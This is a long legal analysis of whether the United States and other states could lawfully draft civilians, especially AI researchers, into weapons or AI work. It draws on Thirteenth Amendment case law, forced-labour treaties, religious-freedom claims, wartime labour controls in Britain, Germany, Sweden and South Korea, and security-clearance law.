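During the First World War, men convicted of resisting the draft argued that conscription was involuntary servitude. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected their argument in the *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918). In his only sentence on the point, which Chan Robles' *Situations in Which the Amendment Is Inapplicable* reproduces, Chief Justice White wrote that he could not conceive how a citizen's "supreme and noble duty" to defend the nation in a declared war could amount to servitude.

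The Court had given a fuller explanation two years earlier, in a case about road repair. Florida required able-bodied men aged 21 to 44 to work on local roads for six ten-hour days a year, send a substitute, or pay $3. A man named Butler did none of these and received thirty days in jail.

In *Butler v. Perry* (1916), the Supreme Court upheld Butler's conviction. Justice McReynolds traced compulsory road work back to medieval England and noted that 27 American states had such laws in 1889. The Northwest Territory had required road work while banning involuntary servitude in almost the same words as the Thirteenth Amendment. McReynolds reasoned that the Amendment targeted labour resembling slavery and did not prohibit enforcing "those duties which individuals owe to the State", such as serving in the army or on a jury.

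*Butler* supports two different rules. If the decision rested on history, the exception covers only traditional duties, which do not include training neural networks. If it rested on the duty owed to the state, a legislature might be able to create new duties. Lower courts have sometimes taken the broader view. OnLabor's *When Is Forced Labor Consistent with the General Basic System* describes how the Ninth Circuit used *Butler*'s language to let the government enforce child support with imprisonment, partly because it served the public finances.

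### Whether Congress could draft civilians into a laboratory

No court has ruled on a general American labour draft, because Congress has never enacted one. Congress came close in 1945 with the May-Bailey bill. According to Time's *A Congress Unconvinced*, the bill would have let draft boards move men aged 18 to 45 into essential industries and keep them there. A Senate committee then blocked it, according to Time's *So Many Voices*.

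The best judicial support for a labour draft comes from Judge Sibley of the Fifth Circuit in *Heflin v. Sanford* (1944). Heflin, a conscientious objector who had refused to report to a civilian work camp, complained that he would receive little or no pay and had a child to support. Sibley answered that the Thirteenth Amendment concerns compulsion, not wages. By the same logic, a generous salary would not make a labour draft constitutional. Sibley then went much further, writing that a total war might require work from everyone and that Congress could make "such a total call" under its powers to declare war and raise armies.

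Sibley did not need to go that far to decide the case, because Congress could have put Heflin in the army and the camp was a concession to his conscience. The Ninth Circuit relied on this point in *Howze v. United States* (1959), when a young farm worker objected to compulsory work for the Los Angeles County charities department. The court said he had misdescribed the law, since compulsory civilian labour "does not stand alone" but is an alternative to military service. In *United States v. Virgil Ross Manning* (1973), the Fifth Circuit similarly treated civilian work as a condition that Congress may attach to a draft exemption. These rulings would do little to help a government that wanted to draft a 50-year-old computer scientist whom it would never send to the army.

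A government lawyer would reply that Congress can raise an army only if somebody equips it. A federal judge in Louisiana wrote in *United States v. Thorn* (1970) that Congress could provide for national preparedness even in peacetime, quoting an earlier decision that defence takes "more than the strength of arms alone". If a war depended on an AI system that only a few hundred people could build, drafting those people might help the army more than drafting another division of infantry.

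Critics of compulsory national service deny that Congress has the power to require it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2018), a legal blog, argued that the Constitution lets Congress raise armies but contains no similar power to demand civilian service. That argument is persuasive for a program that sends teenagers to clean parks, but less so for work in a weapons laboratory. DeNault (2020), in *Power to Conscript a Police Force*, concluded that federal conscription has traditionally been limited to military and foreign affairs, and therefore doubted that Congress could draft police officers. Work on missile guidance falls within that limit, but work on an AI model that the government wants mainly for economic growth probably does not.

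An earlier post on the same blog, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why Mandatory National Service is Unconstitutional under the Thirteenth Amendment*, adopts the historical reading of *Butler* and points out that the United States has no tradition of lengthy civilian service. The work required in *Butler*, six days a year near home with the option of paying $3 instead, is also a very small burden compared with two years in a secure laboratory.

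Who the employer is may matter as much as how long the service lasts. Butler would have worked on a public road, while a researcher drafted into a private AI company would work under its managers and for its shareholders' profit, and could go to prison for quitting. That is close to what *Pollock* condemned. In 1914 the Supreme Court even struck down a system in which a convicted offender could have a private employer pay his fine, and then faced prosecution if he stopped working for that employer. But the government could answer that private companies build most American weapons, so a researcher's work there still serves the public.

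Peacetime would add another difficulty, because the 1918 ruling assumed a declared war and Congress has not declared one since 1942. When the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear *Holmes v. United States* (1968), Justice Douglas objected that it had never decided whether Congress could conscript anyone without a declaration. Justice Stewart replied that the case concerned only a limited period of service, with a civilian alternative, and did not raise the power to send draftees to fight abroad. In another case that year, the Court called the power to conscript for military service "beyond question", so Douglas's doubt is now weaker for soldiers but remains serious for civilians.

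Judges would probably uphold a draft of a year or two into a government weapons laboratory during a major war, particularly if it exempted hardship cases. *Compulsory Labor in a National Emergency* (LeRoy, 2006) found that courts in such emergencies rarely side with an individual who stands in the way of the public's welfare. A researcher would have a much better chance in court if Congress drafted her in peacetime to work indefinitely for a private company.

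Congress could also avoid much of the dispute by drafting researchers into the army and assigning them to a laboratory. They would then be subject to military discipline, but the statutory exemption for conscientious objectors would also apply to them.

### Why a president would need a statute

The President could not draft researchers into weapons or AI work without Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies, and in *Youngstown* the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Drafting an industry's workers is a greater intrusion than seizing its buildings. The President also could not make refusal a crime by executive order, because only Congress can define federal crimes.

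Declaring a national emergency would not let the President assign civilians to jobs, because a declaration activates powers that Congress has already written into other statutes, and none of them grants that authority. The priority power in the Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts. Even a military draft would need a new law, since the general authority to induct men expired in 1973.

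Reservists are an exception, because in a declared emergency the President can call members of the Ready Reserve to active duty for up to two years, whatever their civilian jobs. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as reserve officers, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil of OpenAI. All four volunteered, and very few AI researchers have done the same.

### The forced-labour treaties

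The basic international definition of forced labour comes from Convention 29 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency. Because a labour draft threatens unwilling workers with a penalty, it meets this definition unless an exception applies.

| Treaty | Exception for military service | Exception for emergencies | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Convention 29 (1930) | Compulsory service, for work "of a purely military character" | War, disaster or any circumstance that endangers the existence or well-being of all or part of the population | China, Russia, South Korea and European states, but not the United States |
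| ILO Convention 105 (1957) | None stated | None stated | The United States, China, Russia and European states |
| International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 8 (1966) | Military service, and national service for recognised objectors | An emergency or calamity "threatening the life or well-being of the community" | The United States, Russia, South Korea and European states; China has signed but not ratified |
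| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 4 (1950) | Military service, and substitute service for recognised objectors | The same words as the covenant | The 46 members of the Council of Europe |

Convention 29 exempts conscripts' work only if it is "purely military", so a state can make a conscript write targeting software for his own unit, but it can't normally use conscription to supply programmers to a company that sells a general-purpose model. The European Court of Human Rights also reads its military exception narrowly. In *Chitos v. Greece* (2015), it held that the exception covers conscripts but not career officers. Greece could ask an army doctor who resigned to repay some of the cost of his training, but it violated Article 4 by pressing him too hard for the money. A state that paid for a researcher's doctorate would face similar limits if it sought repayment.

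A ban on resignations can also be forced labour, even if the workers took their jobs willingly. The ILO's committee of experts, which reviews how states apply the conventions, objects to laws that stop employees from leaving after reasonable notice. In its view, such a law turns a contract into compulsory service.

All the treaties except Convention 105 also exempt normal civic duties from their bans on forced labour. The Human Rights Committee held in *Faure v. Australia* (2005) that an exceptional measure cannot count as a normal civic duty. A special law for a few hundred AI researchers would have great difficulty passing that test.

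Convention 105 bans forced labour for specific purposes, including economic development, labour discipline, and punishment for political opinions or for striking. A government would violate it by drafting only the employees who had signed a petition against its contracts, however urgent the work, or by drafting researchers mainly to help its companies win export markets. The ILO's experts do not automatically apply Convention 29's exceptions to Convention 105.

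American researchers could rarely enforce these treaties, because judges would probably decline to apply Convention 105 directly, as they do with the covenant. A European researcher could take her case to the European Court of Human Rights after losing in her national courts. The ILO can investigate and publicly criticise a government, but it can't free a researcher from forced work.

### Whether a technological race is an emergency

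A government in an AI race might argue that a rival who won could disable its defences or dominate it permanently. If that is true, the danger surely threatens the life or well-being of the population, and the treaties' wording is broad enough to cover it.

The ILO's experts interpret the emergency exception more narrowly, requiring a sudden and unforeseen event that demands an immediate response. They also allow compulsory work only for as long as the situation strictly requires it. An AI race that has lasted for years is unlikely to count as unforeseen. The government has had time to raise salaries, train people and recruit abroad, so it would struggle to explain why it needs compulsion. The race also has no obvious end, and the government could cite each new model to justify another year of forced work.

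In the closest European precedent, Norway ordered a newly qualified dentist named Iversen in 1960 to work for a year in its remote north, where it had trouble filling posts. He left after a few months, and a court fined him. In 1963 the European Commission of Human Rights rejected his complaint by six votes to four. Four of the six thought the work was not forced labour, because it was short, well paid and within his profession, and Norway had advertised the post first. The other two relied on the emergency exception.

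Norway's shortage was neither sudden nor life-threatening, so *Iversen* helps a government that wants to draft specialists for a short time. But few people object to dentistry on grounds of conscience, and a year of practising it in a fishing village is very different from building weapons. The decision is also old and came from a divided body. It would be a poor guide to how the court would treat work in a weapons laboratory today.

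States can also suspend some rights in a war or other public emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The threat must be actual or imminent, but the European court has been fairly lenient about how long the emergency may last. In *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the court accepted that the threat from al-Qaeda after 2001 qualified, although it had continued for years. But it ruled against Britain for detaining foreign suspects without trial, because the measure discriminated against them and went further than the threat required.

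A general fear of falling behind would therefore probably not justify a labour draft, but credible evidence of an imminent attack might. Even then, the exception would cover work on stopping that attack, and extending it to work on the next generation of AI models would be much harder.

### A religious objector under a direct order

An American with religious reasons for refusing could also use the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993. If the federal government substantially burdens someone's religious exercise, the Act requires it to prove that applying the burden to that particular person furthers a compelling interest and is the least restrictive means of doing so. The Act binds the federal government, not private employers. An engineer whose company assigns her to work under a production order would find it difficult to use, because the government has not ordered her to do anything.

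Suppose Congress drafts 900 AI researchers into a government laboratory for two years, and anyone who refuses faces up to five years in prison. Hannah, a Mennonite, receives an order to train a model that schedules missile strikes. She tells the laboratory in writing that her faith forbids her to help kill people.

The threat of prison is a substantial burden, and Hannah's religious objection need only be sincere. The government might argue that a programmer is too far removed from the killing for her faith to matter, but the Supreme Court refused to judge that sort of religious reasoning in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), much as it had in *Thomas*.

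National defence is generally a compelling interest, but the government has to explain why it needs Hannah in particular. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), the government tried to stop a small church from using a hallucinogenic tea in its worship, arguing that drug laws allow no exceptions. The Court unanimously required evidence that this one exception would cause harm. If seven of the 900 researchers object, the laboratory can hardly claim that it will fail without them. That argument would be even weaker if the statute already excused parents of young children. If Hannah were one of three people who could finish a system needed within weeks, the government might well win on this point.

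The government would still have to show that no less restrictive option would work. It could assign Hannah to medical or safety research, offer her civilian service like that of draft objectors, or pay a volunteer enough to take her place. *Hobby Lobby* suggests that the government may have to spend some money to avoid burdening a believer. Hannah would therefore have a good chance of getting different work, but a much smaller chance of being released from service altogether.

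Judges might be more cautious if the laboratory were part of the armed forces. In 2022, Navy special forces personnel used the Act to challenge the military's Covid vaccine requirement. While the case continued, the Supreme Court allowed the Navy to consider their vaccination status when deciding deployments and assignments.

A Catholic colleague who objects only to autonomous weapons could bring the same claim, since the Act does not require opposition to all war. The government would cite *Gillette* to argue that it needs a uniform rule, but that case was decided before the Act was passed, and the men in it wanted complete release from service rather than reassignment to another project.

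Officials who punish a believer may also have to pay damages personally. The Supreme Court allowed such claims in *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), brought by Muslim men who said that FBI agents had put them on the No Fly List for refusing to become informants. An appeals court later gave the agents immunity, partly because the men had not told them that their objection was religious. Hannah's written notice would also matter here because it would tell officials the basis of her objection.

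Congress could defeat all these claims by stating in the draft law that the Act does not apply. Hannah would then have to rely on the First Amendment, which offers much less protection against general laws.

Her colleague Peter is an atheist who is just as certain that building the strike planner is wrong. His claim is weaker because the Act protects "exercise of religion". In *Welsh*, the Court treated strong moral beliefs as religious, but it was interpreting the draft statute. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), it said that a philosophical and personal choice like Thoreau's would not receive the constitutional protection it gave the Amish. Courts often use such cases to interpret the Act. Peter could argue that excusing Hannah but not him favours religion unconstitutionally, as Justice Harlan thought in *Welsh*. But in 2005 the Court unanimously upheld a similar statute that protected only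 the religious exercise of prisoners and others in state institutions. Peter would have a stronger claim if Congress copied the military exemption into the labour draft, because *Welsh* would then cover him, provided that he opposed all war.

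## How states have drafted civilians into defence work

Judge Sibley wrote in 1944 that a total war might require work from everyone. Britain had taken the power to compel people to work in 1940, and it jailed some who refused. German and Swedish statutes still provide for a labour draft in a future war. Other governments have used indirect pressure, exempting scientists from military service only while they stay in approved jobs. Both methods make it harder for objectors to resign, which is their simplest remedy.

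### Britain's power to direct anyone

On 22 May 1940, as German troops reached the Channel coast, the British government made Defence Regulation 58A. It let the Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, or his officers direct "any person in the United Kingdom" to do any work the minister thought they could do. In August 1941 an MP asked whether the country now had industrial conscription. Bevin replied that the House of Commons had approved the powers unanimously, according to Hansard (1941), the record of parliamentary debates.

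Officials rarely began with an order. Parker's official history, *Manpower* (1957), describes how the ministry registered people by age, interviewed those it thought it could move, and offered them a choice of urgent vacancies. Anyone who refused them all could receive a direction, which they could appeal to a local board. The ministry had issued 1,086,698 directions by mid-1945. About 762,000 of these moved men between building and civil engineering sites. Only about 325,000 were for other work, in a country with over 22 million people in industry, civil defence and the forces. Parker thought the power worked mainly as a threat, because people accepted jobs knowing that officials could otherwise compel them. The number of directions therefore understates the extent of compulsion.

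From spring 1941, workers in workplaces listed under Essential Work Orders needed an official's permission to quit. Their employers needed permission to dismiss them, except for serious misconduct, and had to guarantee them a weekly wage. According to Bevin in Hansard, breaking an order carried a penalty of up to three months in prison and a £100 fine, or two years and £500 in the most serious prosecutions.

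Prosecutions were few at first. Hansard (1942) records that the ministry had prosecuted seven people for leaving listed workplaces by the end of 1941. By April 1942 it had prosecuted 142 women for refusing orders or directions, and 16 of them had gone to prison, according to another answer in Hansard (1942). In January 1944 the anarchist newspaper War Commentary reprinted a report that Elsie Howard, aged 19, had received a month in jail at Nottingham for leaving her job. It claimed that more than 1,000 workers had gone to prison under these rules. The newspaper was campaigning against the rules, but Bevin's figures in Hansard are from almost two years earlier and do not contradict the claim.

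The regulation had no conscience clause. A woman called up for the armed forces could ask a tribunal to recognise her as an objector, but someone directed to a factory could not. In October 1942 an MP raised the case of Mary Cockcroft of Sowerby Bridge, who was not yet twenty. The ministry had prosecuted her twice for ignoring a direction, and she was serving two months in prison without having appeared before a tribunal. A junior minister replied that officials did not, in practice, direct known objectors to work closely connected with the military side of the war (Hansard, 1942). This practice would have helped many pacifist scientists, but it depended on official goodwill and gave even less protection to a scientist who objected only to one weapon.

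The regulation could be applied to scientists. The ministry kept a central register of scientists and technicians, and Bevin told MPs that one purpose of directions was to make proper use of people with special skill (Hansard, 1941). The powers also outlasted the war, and Hansard lists several labour orders under Regulation 58A that were still in force in March 1949.

### American job controls and the failed bill of 1945

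The United States never gave officials a comparable power. The War Manpower Commission, which President Roosevelt created in April 1942, worked mainly by controlling whom employers could hire. A machinist could quit a shipyard, but another war plant normally could not hire him without a statement that he was free to move. Under rules made in 1943, a worker without a statement might have to wait sixty days. A man of military age also risked losing his draft deferment if he left essential work.

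Roosevelt asked Congress for a full labour draft in January 1944 and again a year later. The House of Representatives passed the May-Bailey bill on 1 February 1945 by 246 votes to 165. After a Senate committee resisted, negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a weaker version, which the Senate rejected on 3 April by 46 votes to 29. Trade unions and the main business associations had opposed compulsion. Germany surrendered five weeks after the Senate vote, so the result is weak evidence of what Congress would do if the United States were losing a war.

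### Germany's work-security statute

Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), forbids the state to assign people to particular jobs in peacetime, apart from traditional community duties that fall equally on everyone. Article 12a makes an exception for defence. Parliament used this exception in 1968 to pass a work-security statute, the Arbeitssicherstellungsgesetz. The statute is still in force, but Germany has never applied it, according to *Umsetzung des Arbeitssicherstellungsgesetzes durch die Bundesagentur für Arbeit* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages).

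The statute takes effect if parliament declares a state of defence, meaning that an armed attack on Germany has begun or is imminent. It can also take effect in a state of tension (a serious international crisis likely to lead to such an attack) or if parliament specifically approves its use. All three require a two-thirds majority. An attack on a NATO ally does not activate the statute by itself (Müller, 2024, *Die Wehrpflicht muss weg*), and a race to build better AI clearly would not either.

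Once the statute applies, an employee in a listed sector can't resign without the consent of the state employment agency. The rule covers adults up to the normal pension age, regardless of sex or nationality. The agency must consent if the departure would not harm the supply of labour, or if it would be unreasonable to make the person stay. *Landes- und Bündnisverteidigung* (2025), an overview by the German employers' federation BDA, describes the threshold for unreasonableness as high.

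The agency can also assign people to new jobs in the listed sectors if it cannot find volunteers. It can take men liable for military service from any industry, but it can assign women only to health care and military hospitals, and only in a state of defence. The agency must consider a man's training, experience and personal circumstances. His old job stays open for him, and the state makes up the difference if the new one pays less. Ignoring an assignment is an offence punishable by a fine, or by up to a year in prison in serious cases.

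The list of sectors covers the armed forces, public authorities and essential services such as energy, water and health. Parliament extended it in March 2025, and the government can add others by regulation while the statute applies. The constitution allows the state to assign civilians to work that supplies the armed forces, so a company that writes targeting software for the army could probably be included. Work that supplies civilians qualifies only if it meets their basic needs or keeps them safe, which would exclude most commercial AI.

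Müller explains that men recognised as conscientious objectors remain liable for conscription and are therefore available for civilian assignments. A pacifist programmer could argue that a job building weapons is unreasonable for him, and Article 4(1), which protects freedom of conscience, contains no exception for emergencies. An assigned job is legally an ordinary employment relationship, so he might also argue that it is still covered by the Federal Labour Court's rule in the Beecham case that an employer may not impose an avoidable conflict of conscience. He could then be entitled to refuse the company's weapons work even though he could not leave the company. No court has had to decide either point.

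Researchers would also keep some freedom to strike. Article 9(3) forbids using these emergency powers against industrial disputes over working and economic conditions. A strike for the right to decline weapons assignments might be protected, but one against the government's defence policy probably would not be.

*Sicherheits- und Wirtschaftswende zusammendenken* (2026), from the German employers' association BDA, proposes extending the statute to all permanent residents regardless of nationality and letting the agency assign women to every listed sector. The proposal for women would probably require a constitutional amendment, because Article 12a lets the state assign women only to medical work.

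### Sweden's total defence duty

Sweden's law applies to more people than Germany's. Under its Total Defence Service Act of 1994, every resident aged 16 to 70, including women and foreigners, has a duty to contribute to the country's defence. The government can conscript only citizens for military or civil defence service, but it can impose a general duty of work on everyone else once it has raised the country's state of alert. Most people would fulfil this duty by staying in their jobs, and the authorities could assign others to new ones. Refusal is punishable by fines or imprisonment.

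The Act excuses people from armed service if they have a serious personal conviction against using weapons on other people. It does not clearly cover someone who refuses to design weapons. The state might therefore be able to keep an AI researcher in Stockholm at her laboratory without having any procedure for hearing her objection to what the laboratory makes.

### Deferments as leverage

A government with a military draft can keep scientists in their jobs without ordering them to stay. If it defers or exempts them because of their work, those who leave become liable for conscription.

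In a July 1965 memorandum entitled "Channeling", the American draft agency, the Selective Service System, described steering young men into useful occupations, including engineering and science, as one of the main products of the draft. The memorandum compared a young man's position to being in an uncomfortably warm room with several open doors, all leading to recognised forms of patriotic service. It called the threat of being drafted "the club of induction" and presented indirect pressure as the American alternative to the compulsory assignments of other countries. The agency withdrew the document after student activists publicised it in 1967.

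An engineer who resigned from a missile project in 1966 and then received an induction notice would have struggled to argue that this was forced labour, since the government could lawfully have drafted him from the start. However, the government could not openly use the draft as a punishment, such as by calling a man up early for demonstrating against the war. In *Gutknecht v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not authorised draft boards to speed up the induction of a man who had handed back his draft card in protest. A board could still end a deferment because the job had ended.

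President Nixon stopped granting new occupational deferments in April 1970, but they could quickly return if the draft were revived, because the statute still allows them.

South Korea uses this method today. Nearly all able-bodied men must serve, usually for 18 months in the army. A man with a postgraduate scientific education may instead complete a few weeks of basic training and then work for 36 months at an approved university, institute or company as "technical research personnel". A 2019 government plan reduced the yearly intake from 2,500 to 2,200 by 2026 and reserved 1,000 of those places for doctoral students.

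The participant serves twice as long as a soldier but continues his career. If he leaves his approved position without permission, he can lose his status and have to enlist. He may be able to transfer to another approved employer, though generally only after a waiting period. Refusing a particular project is therefore risky, because he may have to join the army if his manager dismisses him. If he objects to all military service, he can apply for the civilian alternative, but he would have to work in a prison. A researcher who objects only to autonomous weapons would find it hard to qualify for this alternative.

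South Korea's scheme mostly affects young men, and for a limited time. But people in their twenties do a large share of AI research, and a government could keep them at a few chosen laboratories by changing the list of approved employers.

### Soldiers and civilians at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, employed civilians and soldiers in the same laboratories. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, at first intended to commission the scientists at Los Alamos as army officers, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, was willing. But the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher thought military rank would interfere with scientific work, and Bacher told Oppenheimer he would resign the day the laboratory became military. Groves agreed to start with a civilian staff and never commissioned the scientists. They had the most bargaining power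 before they joined, when the government needed their agreement.

Younger men had less choice, because many were losing their draft deferments and the Manhattan Project needed more technicians than it could hire. In 1943 the Army formed the Special Engineer Detachment to assign enlisted men with scientific or technical training to the project's sites. About 1,800 of them were working at Los Alamos by 1945. They often did the same work as civilians, but they lived in barracks on army pay. Theodore Hall, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, started there as a civilian. The Army then inducted him and sent him back to the same laboratory in uniform.

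Hall's induction changed his legal position far more than his job. A civilian at Los Alamos could resign, subject to secrecy rules, but a soldier in the detachment who left was absent without leave or a deserter. A soldier who refused an assignment faced a court martial.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was free to leave Los Alamos because he was a civilian. He had joined the work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first, and he arrived in early 1944 with the British scientific mission. Late that year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their effort, and he asked to go home. American security officers had a file of allegations that he planned to give secrets to the Soviet Union. He disproved much of it. They let him leave on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

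Rotblat's departure shows only that a foreign civilian could follow his conscience and leave the project, although it is sometimes treated as proof that any scientist could. A drafted physicist of 23 with the same opinion would have had to keep working or go to a military prison. Rotblat himself could still have been compelled to work once he reached Britain, because Regulation 58A applied to him again there, although nobody appears to have used it to assign him to weapons work.

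### Technology executives in uniform

In June 2025, four technology executives voluntarily put themselves under military law by accepting commissions in the US Army. They were Andrew Bosworth, Kevin Weil, former OpenAI head of research Bob McGrew, and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a data analysis company with large military contracts. The Army made them lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201, and expected about 120 hours of service a year.

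An executive who holds the commission can still decline a Pentagon project at his technology company, or resign, because the commission does not make his ordinary work a military duty. But military law applies to him whenever he is training or on active duty, and he may then have to do work that he could have refused as a civilian. Wilfully disobeying a superior officer's lawful order is punishable by up to five years in prison in peacetime. While subject to military law, he also commits an offence if he uses contemptuous words against the President or the Secretary of War.

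Besides the two-year call-up allowed in a declared emergency, the government can make him serve until six months after the end of a war declared by Congress. He can't avoid this simply by resigning his commission, because a resignation takes effect only if the Army accepts it. Objecting to one AI system would not qualify him for discharge as a conscientious objector.

The Army is unlikely to court-martial a technology executive over a disagreement about software. It recruited these men for their advice, and a court-martial would make it hard to recruit others. The legal change would matter more if the Army offered such commissions to hundreds of researchers and then went to war. Researchers who had not joined would keep their civilian rights.

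### What a draft of AI specialists would require

Congress would first have to pass a new law to draft researchers. Restoring the draft authority that expired in 1973 would miss most of the people the government wanted. Men must register from 18 until they turn 26. Their liability for service generally also ends at 26, or at 35 if they have had a deferment, and many leading researchers are older. The law also excludes women, and it exempts foreigners on temporary visas such as the H-1B while they keep that status.

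The defence authorisation act for 2026 will make the draft register more complete. From 18 December 2026, a year after the act became law, the Selective Service System must use other federal records to register eligible men automatically. Until then, they have to register themselves. The change does not authorise anyone's induction or extend registration to women. It also does not require a list of occupations, so the government would know a man's age and address but not whether he can do AI work.

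The best American precedent for drafting specialists is the doctor draft, which began in 1950 during the Korean War. Congress made doctors and dentists liable up to the age of 50, far beyond the ordinary limit. The first to be called were those who had trained at government expense or had avoided service in the previous war by staying in medical school. The Selective Service System still has plans for drafting health workers, including women, but it could use them only if Congress approved.

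*Orloff v. Willoughby* (1953) suggests what rights a drafted specialist would have. Orloff, a doctor conscripted under this law, refused to say whether he had been a Communist, and the Army would not make him an officer. He asked the courts to release him or order the Army to commission him. The government conceded that it had to give drafted doctors medical work. The Supreme Court accepted this but granted neither of Orloff's requests, because it thought judges should not supervise the Army's assignments. If Congress drafted AI specialists on the same terms, a researcher could probably insist on AI work, but she could not expect a court to decide whether she worked on targeting or fraud detection.

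Officials would also find it harder to decide which AI researchers to draft than which doctors. Doctors have licences, so officials can agree on who counts as one and find them. An AI researcher may have a doctorate in physics or no degree, and her skills may be out of date in two years. In 2003, officials at the Selective Service System proposed registering men and women up to the age of 34 and recording critical skills such as computing, but the Pentagon did not adopt the proposal.

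Congress later asked the National Commission on Military, National, and Public Service to consider changing the draft to bring in people with skills in medicine, languages, computing and other fields, regardless of age or sex. The commission preferred voluntary measures in its final report, *Inspired to Serve* (2020). It proposed a reserve of people with critical skills whom the military could call up in an emergency. Members would agree in advance to serve, as the executives in Detachment 201 have. The commission did recommend extending draft registration to women, which Congress has not done.

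For research, a voluntary reserve is probably more useful than compulsion. A reluctant researcher can spend months on ideas she knows are poor, and her manager may never be able to prove it, whereas an official can check whether a drafted lorry driver has delivered his load. Compulsion would work better for people maintaining existing systems, because their tasks are more predictable and their failures easier to notice. A government might also use the threat of a draft to make researchers accept contracts, as British officials used directions to make people accept vacancies.

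### The oath of new citizens

Many AI researchers in the United States are immigrants, and those who become citizens take a naturalisation oath that their American-born colleagues are not required to take. They swear that, when the law requires it, they will bear arms, perform noncombatant military service, and perform "work of national importance under civilian direction". The last phrase comes from the rules for American conscientious objectors in the Second World War, as Woodall describes.

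The oath that naturalised US citizens take includes a promise to do work when the law requires it. This promise does not allow an official to send a naturalised engineer to a weapons laboratory, because no law now in force requires that work. If Congress passed a labour draft, the draft itself would impose the duty, on people born in the United States as well as on naturalised citizens. The government might quote the oath to an objector in court, but a promise to do what the law requires adds little to its case if she is arguing that the law is unconstitutional.

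An applicant for citizenship who opposes all war on religious grounds, as the courts have interpreted those words, can leave out the oath's promises to bear arms and to perform noncombatant service in the army. The law has no exemption from the promise to do civilian work of national importance, so a pacifist researcher must still make it, and the oath does not exclude weapons research from that work.

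## Security clearances and secrecy duties

No current American law requires a civilian to apply for a security clearance, and a researcher who holds one may resign as freely as anyone else. The clearance does not oblige her to accept a project, but her promise to keep secrets binds her for life. While she stays in the job, the government can withdraw her clearance. She may then lose that job and be unable to get most others in her field, even if nobody formally dismisses her for refusing a project.

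### From application to debriefing

A researcher can apply for a security clearance only if an employer with classified work sponsors her. She completes the SF-86, a long questionnaire about her finances, relatives, past jobs and foreign contacts. Investigators check her answers, and an adjudicator decides whether she can be trusted with classified information.

Before a researcher sees anything classified, she signs a nondisclosure agreement, the SF-312. The Federation of American Scientists report *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* put the number of people who had to sign this contract at nearly five million. The signer promises not to reveal classified information to unauthorised people and agrees to give the government any money she earns from revealing it. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she has to ask before disclosing it. The government's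 *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet* reprints the form and the laws behind it. An undecided researcher should read it before she signs, because she cannot withdraw her signature later.

If a programme's purpose is classified, a researcher may have to accept the secrecy rules before anyone will tell her whether the work involves targeting. She can still decline the work once she knows, but she is not allowed to tell outsiders what she declined.

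While a researcher has access to classified information, she must report foreign travel, usually in advance, and close or continuing relationships with foreigners. This makes it harder to look discreetly for a job at a laboratory abroad.

When a cleared researcher leaves, the agency gives her a final briefing. Under a rule of the Information Security Oversight Office (2011), it must remind her of her continuing duty of secrecy and the penalties for breaking it, and make her return classified documents. *Title 32 CFR 2003.20* of the Code of Federal Regulations lets agencies choose whether to have departing staff sign an acknowledgement on the SF-312. Refusing to sign would not end her duty, because it comes from the agreement she signed at the start. ClearanceJobs' *What is the SF-312?* (2023) describes silence as the only requirement that lasts forever.

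### Losing a clearance

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that repaired nuclear-armed Trident submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking problems, and because he had left two convictions off his job application. Every post at the base was sensitive, so the Navy could not reassign him and dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

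In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could review whether Egan's job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures, but not whether the Navy was right to deny him the clearance. Justice Blackmun wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. Granting one requires predicting whether a person might reveal secrets, and he thought an outside body could not reasonably review such a prediction.

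The government can therefore remove someone who refuses work much more easily by revoking their clearance than by dismissing them for the refusal. An agency that dismissed an engineer for declining a project might have to defend its reasons, but if it revokes her clearance, it only has to show that her job required one. The national security exception in Title VII works in a similar way. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), the Federal Circuit applied *Egan* to federal employees in "sensitive" posts without access to classified information, so a nationalized AI effort could extend this treatment to its civil servants by labelling their jobs sensitive.

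Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, argued that *Egan* was originally about what Congress had intended, and that officials have since cited it to claim much broader presidential powers. The opinion leaves room for Congress to provide otherwise, so a statute could let employees challenge the reasons for revoking a clearance.

The law is less clear when the government denies or revokes a clearance for an unconstitutional reason. FAS's *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights* describes a petition asking the Supreme Court to settle the question, in a lawsuit against the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Court declined to hear it. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit refused to consider constitutional objections from an FBI agent who had lost his clearance after polygraph tests. In 2018 President Trump announced he was revoking the clearance of John Brennan, a former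 CIA director who had criticised him. A researcher who believed her public criticism had cost her a clearance would therefore have an uncertain case, even with good evidence of the motive.

Losing a clearance can severely reduce a person's income. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, earned $18,000 a year as general manager of a company that made equipment for the Navy. The Navy withdrew his clearance in 1953 over alleged Communist associations, so he lost his job. He found no other work in aeronautics and eventually became an architectural draftsman at $4,400 a year. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the President had authorised the Navy to withdraw his clearance without letting him confront his accusers. Defence contractors' employees can now usually get a hearing before an administrative judge.

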